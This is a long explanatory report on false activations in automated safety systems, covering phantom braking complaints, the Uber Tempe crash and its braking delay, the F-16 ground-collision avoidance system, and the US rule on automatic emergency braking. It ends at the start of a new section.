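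How much the driver's override helps depends on how long the braking lasts. A truck decelerating at 5 metres per second squared loses 5 mph in less than half a second, so most of the events Daimler described would be over before the driver could respond. A full stop from 67 mph takes 6 seconds at that rate, and a driver who floors the accelerator after 1.5 seconds limits the loss to about 17 mph. The override is therefore most useful in the rare long events, which are also the most dangerous, provided the driver knows how it works.

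Some owners turn AEB off in advance, as one French driver does for every journey. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, quotes a Honda owner who complained in October 2018 of three near-accidents in a month and had begun deactivating the system. Turning AEB off takes too long once the car has started braking, because the driver has to find the switch while the car behind is closing in.

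### Why complaints cannot give a true rate

The reports per 1,000 vehicles in the table do not measure how often AEB brakes falsely, because NHTSA counts vehicles. A truck that brakes falsely every week counts once, and the affected Teslas may have averaged seven reports each.

A single complaint can also cover many events. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11530075*, from a company operating more than 700 trucks, describes excessive numbers of false emergency braking events and of short brake pulses that warn a driver who is following too closely. It could cover hundreds of events, some of them warning pulses rather than emergency braking.

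The overlap between two lists of reports gives a rough idea of how many vehicles are missing from both. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA had 106 complaints and Honda knew of 412 reports, but these concerned only 475 different cars, so the lists share at most 43 cars. If they share 43, Honda's records include 41% of NHTSA's 106 cars. If Honda's records also include 41% of all affected cars, the total number of affected cars is about 412 / 0.41, or 1,000.

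That estimate is more than twice the reported number, but it is probably still too low. Owners who complain to one organisation are more likely to complain to the other, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. Owners who never complain appear on neither list. But the estimate also includes complaints that may not have involved false braking.

Publicity seems to have raised the number of Honda complaints, as it may have raised Tesla's. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists the reference numbers of all 1,294 Honda complaints. About 170 of them fall within a run of 1,250 consecutive numbers, so around one in seven complaints to the agency in that run concerned Honda's braking, compared with about one in 460 across the list's full range of nearly 600,000 numbers. The list has no dates, but the run lies between the numbers of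 a Tesla complaint from 2021 and another from September 2022. The cluster probably reflects news coverage of the investigation NHTSA opened in February 2022. By July 2024 the total had reached 1,397, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024).

Comparing reports per vehicle also leaves out the distance driven, which none of the four opening documents gives. A long-haul truck may cover 100,000 miles a year and a family car 12,000, so if their rates per vehicle were equal, the cars would have about eight times as many reports per mile.

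A complaint does not establish that the road was clear, because the driver may have overlooked a car pulling out or a steel plate that the radar correctly detected. Volkswagen's log can confirm that the car braked by itself on a certain day, but it does not record what was ahead. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Daimler for the location and road features of each event, the stored braking data, and whether anyone had confirmed or reproduced the problem. A record of braking at the location of a known bridge would be much stronger evidence than a driver's memory.

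Video would be better still. Detroit, the Daimler brand that makes Detroit Assurance, advertises a newer version with a feature that saves 20 to 30 seconds of footage of the road and the driver during a severe event. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11516552*, the operator of a 2023 Cascadia, also newer than the trucks under investigation, reported emergency braking at a railway crossing on a straight road in sunshine. The operator had video from the truck, but NHTSA's complaint system would not accept the format.

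Calculating the true rate of unneeded braking would require recordings of every activation in a large fleet, reviewers to judge whether each was justified, and the total distance driven. Manufacturers may have some of this information, but little of it is public. In its public reply to NHTSA, which uses data gathered up to August 2024, Honda refers the agency to confidential files for its table of incidents and records of braking events.

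## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe and the cost of suppressing false stops

Engineers can reduce false stops by making the software wait before it brakes. Uber did this in the self-driving cars it was testing in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

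Unlike the Teslas, Hondas and trucks, this car did all the driving. It was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency. The crash is still relevant to false stops because Uber had designed the car's emergency response to avoid them.

### The last six seconds

The car was following a mapped test route on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Uber's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its type and earlier positions.

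| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
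| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer round; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; delay ends, alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
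| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was already slowing a little because its route turned right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar had detected Herzberg from about 107 m away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. She covered roughly 9 m in those 5.6 seconds, so two positions measured a second apart would have shown her moving about a metre and a half towards the car's lane. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators sometimes met people crossing mid-block. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

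### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it feared false alarms would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

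If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The limits served the same purpose as the delay, because they made any false stop milder. Uber had some reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not record how many followed an unnecessary stop.

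The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, calls the operator "the primary countermeasure", whom Uber expected to intervene if a collision was truly imminent and not a software error. This makes sense if the operator is watching, because a person can usually tell a pedestrian from a false detection. But the software gave no alert when the delay began, and its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to act on.

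The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the car's moving time looking down towards it, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. The NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and notice its failures less often when failures are rare.

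Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The technical reasons Uber and Volvo gave were that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Early news coverage blurred the difference between Uber's reasons for delaying its own system's braking and for disabling Volvo's AEB. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's AEB to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Connecticut Public (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber gives that reason for not enabling emergency braking under computer control. The final report attributes the one-second delay to concern about false stops, and the disabling of Volvo's system to radar interference and conflicting brake commands.

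### What one second cost

The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began and travelled about 19 m during it, which left only 3 or 4 m.

Stopping from 43.2 mph in 22 m requires a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was above Uber's limit of 7 but below the 9 that Tempe police found the car could reach on that road. Full braking at the start of the delay could therefore just have prevented the collision, while braking within Uber's limit would have been too weak. The table gives the car's estimated speed at the point of impact under different responses, all starting 1.2 seconds before the crash.

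| Response | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Wait one second, then brake fully | About 36 mph |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits on deceleration and jerk | 30 to 35 mph |
| Brake at 3 metres per second squared for a second, then fully | About 30 mph |
| Brake at once at up to 7 metres per second squared, with a jerk limit of 20 | About 22 mph |
| Brake fully at once | Stops 1 to 2 m short |

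Apart from the jerk limits, these estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly. If they took 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking would end in an impact at just under 20 mph. Even so, the differences in impact speed matter because energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 22 mph has about a third of the energy of one at 39 mph.

Removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed by less than 10 mph. With a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left. The delay and the limits, each a seemingly modest precaution, together ruled out any useful braking.

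The delay also began too late to work well. A pause before braking helps to filter out a reflection that lasts a few tenths of a second, but the software had already been detecting something in or beside the road for more than four seconds. If it had counted that time towards confirming the object, it would not have needed another second. If it had predicted Herzberg's path 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 m away, the car could have stopped by braking at a moderate 2.7 metres per second squared. That was well inside Uber's limits, so the delay would never have started.

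### Volvo's simulations

Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded if they had been on. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle over 20 runs and assumed that the driver did nothing. The collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

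The warning alone might have prevented the collision. With 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.3 seconds could have stopped in time. The operator took about a second to react after she looked up.

The simulations show that an ordinary production system would have had enough time to prevent the death if it had detected Herzberg when Volvo assumed it would. They can't show that it would have done so. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, a straight path, a constant walking speed and detection at 50 m. Volvo's pedestrian braking worked at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was doing between 43 and 44 when AEB would have acted. Avoiding the crash in 17 out of 20 simulations also doesn't mean an 85% chance of avoiding it in reality, because Volvo chose the variations and they were not a random sample of what might have happened.

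Tests on real cars support the simulations. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

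Every run and test had a real obstacle in the road, so none of them measured how often Volvo's AEB would have braked unnecessarily on Uber's test routes, the risk that Uber's delay addressed.

### Three ways to suppress false stops

Confirming an obstacle can take more than the minimum number of readings. Suppose a sensor gives a false detection in 5% of readings and detects a real obstacle in 90%, and each reading is independent. If the system requires three detections in a row, the chance that three readings falsely confirm an obstacle is about 1 in 8,000. But the first three readings confirm a real obstacle only 73% of the time, so the system has to wait longer in more than a quarter of cases. If the count restarts whenever the object's classification changes, the system could wait indefinitely to confirm someone like Herzberg.

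During a one-second wait before braking, a car travels 11 m at 25 mph, 20 m at 45 mph and 31 m at 70 mph. Full braking during that second would have slowed a car going 45 mph by about 20 mph.

*A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) separates the time a computer needs to process each image from the time an algorithm needs to determine that an object exists. Faster computers shorten only the first. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) argues that any algorithm has to trade accuracy against delay, and proposes one that detects objects as early as possible for a chosen level of false alarms.

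Waiting for more frames also helps less when a system has to catch nearly everything. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that checks a 3D object detector while it runs. The best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half of its target cases and 76% when it caught 95%. In a related test, also with 95% caught, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 83% to 77%.

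Requiring sensors to agree avoids the wait. Requiring only two of three to agree, as in the landing check on Amazon's older drone, reduces misses as well as false stops. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes this kind of majority vote to deal with both missed objects and "ghost" objects, which the system detects but which aren't there.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's system for motorway traffic jams, which drives at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In its worked example for emergency braking, a camera, a lidar and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the car brakes when at least two sensors detect a pedestrian, it fails to brake for about 1.1 pedestrians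 in 100,000. Requiring all three to agree would raise that to about 1 in 170.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and its figures, according to the paper, are chosen for clarity rather than realism. A vote also can't correct an error in the software that interprets the sensors. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected Herzberg in time, but the software mispredicted her path. Three sensors feeding the same path prediction would have led to the same wrong answer. In BMW's design, each sensor has its own tracking and its own check of the safe distance, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

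Braking gently at first slows the car while the software gathers more evidence. If the detection is false, one second of braking at 3 metres per second squared slows the car by about 7 mph, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react ends up about 4.5 m closer. If the obstacle is real, the car has slowed, but less than it would have under full braking. In the Tempe estimates, gentle braking during the delay would have cut the impact speed by 6 mph compared with waiting, while immediate full braking might have avoided the collision.

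A permanent cap on braking force is a cruder version of the same idea. Werling and colleagues consider it an effective safeguard in driver-assistance systems, because a driver can handle the milder errors that remain. They argue that it fails once a car drives itself, since the driver can no longer be relied on to step in. Uber used a cap suited to an attentive driver in a car that gave its operator little to do.

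### What Uber changed and what the NTSB recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. It had also raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking can increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software now braked even when it could only reduce the impact speed. It also kept each object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

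Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's brake command takes priority, so that Volvo's warning and automatic emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. That version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked more than 4 seconds before it. This is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar events, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong.

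Uber also reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking after it removed the delay. That suggests the delay may not have been needed at 25 mph on a short, familiar loop. The result may not hold at 45 mph on the Tempe routes, where the software would have had to detect obstacles from further away and a false stop would have been more dangerous. Uber made several other changes at the same time, so the effect of removing the delay can't be isolated.

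The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that would not brake just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and had switched off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions.

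The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments, then voluntary, mandatory for companies testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require applications for such tests and have experts review them before granting permits, and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the six recommendations limits how long a car's software may wait before braking.

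## The F-16 ground-avoidance system, designed first to leave the pilot alone

Uber's software waited a fixed second before it would brake hard, no matter how close the car was to the obstacle. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters also waits, but it keeps recalculating how long it can wait and acts only when that time runs out. If the pilot has not pulled up by then, the system flies the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

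Auto GCAS guards against controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that such crashes were the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters and accounted for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that found the pilot is then incapacitated for 28 seconds. Fighter Sweep, a website about military flying, describes a case in which a fighter could have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

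### From a stored map to a 5-g pull

Auto GCAS uses a stored map of ground heights. The software places the aircraft on the map using position, speed and attitude from the navigation system, and no sensor looks for the ground ahead. A version from the mid-1980s used a radar altimeter, which measures the height directly below the aircraft and so could not detect a mountain in front. The engineers replaced it with the map in 1992.

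The software then scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft. In a turn the fan bends into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground ahead.

At the same time, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. As long as that path clears the ground, the system does nothing. When the path touches the ground profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery.

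Predicting the recovery matters because an aircraft in any dive will hit the ground if it carries on. Take an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) towards flat ground, losing 100 m of height a second. If it holds its speed and pulls n g, its path curves upwards at a rate of g(n − cos γ) / V, where V is the speed, γ the dive angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the height lost until the aircraft is level gives

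height lost = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)].

In a 5 g pull-up, the aircraft loses 134 m of altitude. The system must also allow 100 m for one second of delay and roll, and 30 m as a safety buffer, so it must act at about 264 m above the ground. In a 2 g pull-up, the aircraft would lose 513 m, and the system would have to act nearly four seconds sooner.

A warning would also have to come sooner than an automatic pull-up, because the pilot needs time to react. Allowing two seconds, it would sound at 464 m. A pilot diving at a ground target and planning to pull out at 350 m would hear it on every pass, although nothing was wrong, while the automatic system would not act. Griffin and colleagues report that the F-16's earlier warnings also sounded when nothing was wrong, and that pilots learned to ignore them. Extra training did not reduce the crashes either.

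### Three requirements, in order

Griffin and colleagues give three requirements, in order of priority, from which the engineers derived all the others. The system must do no harm, meaning that it must not cause an accident. It must not interfere with the pilot's mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. Because of this order, the system stays inactive if an attempt to avoid the ground might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission.

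Auto GCAS is designed first to avoid interfering with the pilot. Because every normal landing is a descent into the ground, an interlock keeps the system from acting when the landing gear is down. It therefore cannot stop a pilot from flying into a hill on approach with the gear down.

The engineers put preventing nuisance activations above saving the aircraft because pilots can switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that Auto GCAS could have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. Suppose an earlier trigger would raise that to 99.5%, but the extra interruptions led pilots to switch the system off on one flight in 20. If crashes were equally likely on those flights, the share prevented would fall to 94.5%.

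Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the 5-g pull, which matched their training, and two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Because these pilots had long experience of the system, the interviews are weaker evidence of how an ordinary squadron would view it.

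The argument is a better case for careful tuning than for a strict ranking. Taken literally, the ranking would accept any number of crashes to avoid one needless interruption. But the engineers do accept some interruptions, and LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) write in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* that military versions will always produce a few. Still, an unexpected 5-g pull in the middle of an attack or close to another aircraft can itself be dangerous, which is a reason to rank interference high even if no pilot ever switched the system off.

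Waiting also gives better evidence that the pilot needs help. At 264 m in the example, an alert pilot who wanted to miss the ground would probably have pulled up already, so the lack of any pull suggests that something is wrong with the pilot. At 464 m, it would not.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit.

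### How late is late enough

To find out when a recovery stops being a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers defined a nuisance by time instead of height above the ground, which earlier efforts had used, because 300 m is ample in a shallow descent but may be too little in a steep dive.

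The result is the nuisance budget, the time between when a recovery no longer seems premature and the last moment when the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. The system has to act within this interval, which must therefore be long enough to allow for errors in the map, the position and the predicted path. According to LeClair and colleagues, US Air Force test crews grade such margins by reaction time. More than 8 seconds is routine, less than 2.5 is high risk, and below 1.5 the crew must have a trusted automatic recovery system.

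Researchers call a good activation "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Ozkol state this mathematically, using a definition from earlier work. Let the recovery start at time t₀ and end at t_f, and let t_CPA be the moment when the aircraft is closest to the ground. The activation is nuisance-free if

minimum of |h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t)| over t₀ to t_f = h_buffer

and at least one control input stays at its maximum or minimum permitted value from t₀ until t_CPA.

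The first condition is "timely". The system acted too early if the smallest gap between the aircraft and the ground is larger than the buffer, and too late if it is smaller. In the example, a recovery that began at 464 m would be a nuisance because it would bottom out about 230 m above the ground instead of 30 m. The second condition, "aggressive", rules out a gentle pull that would have to start sooner. An F-16 can pull about 9 g, so a 5-g recovery meets this condition only if the designers have set 5 g as the permitted maximum.

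The definition describes the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. If the map shows a hill that does not exist, a perfectly timed recovery over it satisfies both conditions. The definition also does not allow for a pilot who knowingly flies lower than the buffer. Exact equality is impossible in a real aircraft, because the smallest gap will always be slightly off.

Altunkaya and Ozkol used the definition to design a controller that meets both conditions without the heavy computation needed to predict the whole recovery path. In simulation, it kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in 499 of 500 random dives.

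### False detections from a map

The system uses a stored map of the ground, so glare and radar echoes cannot cause false detections. Its false detections come from errors in the map, in the aircraft's estimate of its own position and in the predicted recovery. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a presentation by the NASA manager of the test programme, lists map, navigation and autopilot precision as the three errors that the flights had to measure.

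The effect of a map or navigation error depends on the terrain. If the map shows a plain 20 m too high, the F-16 in the example recovers a fifth of a second early, which the pilot would hardly notice. If the navigation system places the aircraft 50 m to one side of its true position, the error has no effect over flat ground, but beside a 45-degree slope the software misjudges the ground height by 50 m. Using the highest point in each strip adds to the error, because the software treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it were straight ahead. This makes the system less likely to miss a mountain but more likely to make a false detection in a narrow valley.

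The buffer absorbs such errors by keeping the predicted path a set distance above the mapped ground. A larger buffer prevents more crashes but also causes more nuisance activations. In a steep dive, an extra 50 m makes the system intervene half a second earlier, but for a pilot crossing hills at a height of 100 m, it may make the difference between constant interruptions and none.

Deliberate low flying is the hardest case, because the aircraft really is close to the ground. The system considers only whether the aircraft can still pull up. An F-16 in level flight at 100 m over flat ground is not descending, so its predicted recovery stays clear of the ground. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* lists low-level flights and strafing, in which the pilot dives to fire at the ground, as operations the system should not disturb.

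Integrity checks deal with larger errors. Some of the computers that feed data to Auto GCAS have no backup, so software in the flight controls monitors them and determines whether an automatic recovery is safe. Skoog's stated rule is that the system should manoeuvre only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". When the data are bad, the system does nothing, and the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it.

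Without a forward sensor, the system will also miss anything that is not on the map, such as a newly built mast.

### The pilot's override

Pilots insisted on keeping final authority over the aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery with the stick at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, testing changed their minds. Skoog said that "even the slightest override of the GCAS autopilot in the wrong direction" could take the aircraft below its minimum height. In some recoveries, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

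The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limits of the wing, and could cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick. A disoriented pilot may instinctively push the stick the wrong way, but is unlikely to press the paddle by accident. Drivers can override Honda's system by fully pressing the accelerator, but their foot is already on that pedal, whereas the F-16's paddle has only one function.

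The pilot has to recognise a false recovery to cancel it, which is easier in an F-16 than in a car. An unneeded pull-up takes the aircraft away from the ground and usually into empty sky, so a pilot who does nothing for a few seconds loses height advantage or a target but seldom the aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* recounts how Skoog won over fighter pilots by raising the case of a real emergency with a split second left. They told him, "Take me out of the loop," reasoning that a pilot in that position had clearly misunderstood the situation.

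### Tests, saves and who counts them

In autumn 1998 a US and Swedish team tested Auto GCAS on a modified F-16 in 29 flights with more than 350 manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides. The necessary hardware was too expensive for the rest of the fleet at first, but by 2005 other upgrades had added most of it.

A second programme ended in 2010. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main combat organisation, reports that it included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours. Skoog counts more than 2,500 further recoveries in the 22 years of earlier work on a research F-16.

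The crews aimed at real peaks, after simulating each run. They started with at least 4 seconds in which the pilot could still recover if the system failed, and worked down to 1.5. Staff in a control room monitored the height, speed and dive angle and could call an abort. The system had no failures in 1,670 attempts, so its failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95% confidence, if the test dives resembled real emergencies. To test for nuisance activations, pilots flew separate, ordinary missions in which the system was not supposed to intervene.

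The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year, though the true figure may now be higher. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reported in May that the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the system, but gave no count of aircraft or pilots saved.

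The Air Force counts the saves itself, and its Safety Center can take up to three months to review the data from each possible save, according to Asia Times. Reviewers must judge that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is in little doubt when the pilot is unconscious. In one such case, described by Fighter Sweep, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots while the instructor was telling the student pilot to pull up. At that speed, a 5-g pull out of a 60-degree dive takes about 4,400 feet, or about half that height.

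The Air Force's public accounts of the system give no comparable count of nuisance activations and describe no crash or injury from an unneeded recovery. A harmful one would probably have led to an accident investigation, but a harmless one might not appear in any public record. Some nuisance activations must have occurred, since Edwards Air Force Base mentions changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, buffers and recoveries, partly to reduce nuisance.

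### Bringing the system to small civil aircraft

Private flying has far more of these accidents than the Air Force. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimates that automatic ground avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, or about 110 deaths a year.

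LeClair and colleagues, also working for the FAA, proposed how a manufacturer might certify such a system for light aircraft with a single piston engine. Their report, which is not FAA policy, separates nuisance activations, in which a working system acts earlier than the pilot would like, from erroneous ones, which come from a fault such as a wrong map height and can endanger a safe aircraft.

| Event | Proposed limit, per flight hour |
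|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation in continuous flight at the lowest standard clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to avoid the ground when needed | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, in cruise | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |

The limits come from the rules for systems that prevent collisions between airliners, and they are looser than the FAA usually allows for failures this serious. LeClair and colleagues justify the looser limits with a risk ratio, the number of collisions that occur with the system installed divided by the number that occur without it. The first number includes collisions the system cannot prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. A ratio below one means the system prevents more collisions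 than it causes.

A system that met these limits could still cause more fatal accidents than it prevented. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, so a system that prevented 26% of them would avoid about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. At the limit for cruise, it would create a collision risk once per 100,000 hours, so it would do more good than harm only if fewer than about a quarter of those events ended in a fatal crash. At the looser limit for flight near airports, the share would have to be below 3%.

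The argument therefore depends largely on the pilot being able to step in. LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect, clear alerts and an automatic switch to standby when position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor. They expect a pilot to recognise an erroneous activation easily in daylight and clear weather, but in cloud the pilot would have to check other instruments first.

Boeing's MCAS on the 737 MAX airliner, though not an obstacle-avoidance system, shows how badly an automatic safety function can fail without such protections. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. In two crashes that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, it acted on one faulty sensor and kept re-engaging after the pilots had countered it. LeClair and colleagues conclude from the 737 MAX that a maker must not only prove that its system prevents crashes but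 also look for crashes the system could cause.

A small aircraft cannot recover as the F-16 does, because its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g. Its low speed makes up for much of this. At 60 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, a 2-g pull-up loses only about 22 metres of altitude. A small aircraft can also turn away from a hill. NASA's civil version of the system predicts three escapes (a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn) and acts only when the last usable one is about to become unavailable.

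Hook and colleagues found that this version prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. They also reconstructed 8,241 real flights by Cessna 172 light aircraft around Los Angeles from the positions the aircraft had broadcast, and ran the software on them. It would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or two times an hour, which is 20 times the loosest limit in the table. It would have activated at least once on 34% of the flights.

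Some of those activations were correct, because the pilots were practising emergency landings in open country, and others came from errors in the broadcast data. But most happened near runways, often as a pilot practised landing and taking off again without stopping. Commanding a climb just before touchdown, when the aircraft is slow, could itself cause an accident.

The software already ignored the ground inside a rectangle around each runway. In one month's data, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the rest occurred just outside the rectangles. LeClair and colleagues flew an earlier version of the same software for 61 hours and reported few nuisance activations. Even with none, 61 hours of flying could only show that the rate was below about one in 20 hours.

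The F-16's solution, the landing-gear interlock, would not work on a Cessna 172 because its wheels are normally fixed down. Hook and colleagues instead suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip. A larger zone would remove more false activations but also remove protection from a pilot who descends into a hill on the way to the runway.

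## How the US braking rule tests for false activation

The US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars checks for false activation with two track tests, one using a steel plate and the other a gap between two parked cars. It sets no maximum rate of false activations, whereas the certification proposal for light aircraft would limit nuisance activations to a set number per flight hour.

The rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, as a 2021 infrastructure law required. It covers new cars, vans and pickups with a loaded weight of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). Carmakers must comply from 1 September 2029, though NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move that date to 2031. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which introduced the standard, NHTSA estimated that it would save at least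 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It would cost about $354 million a year, mostly for software.

### What the car has to do

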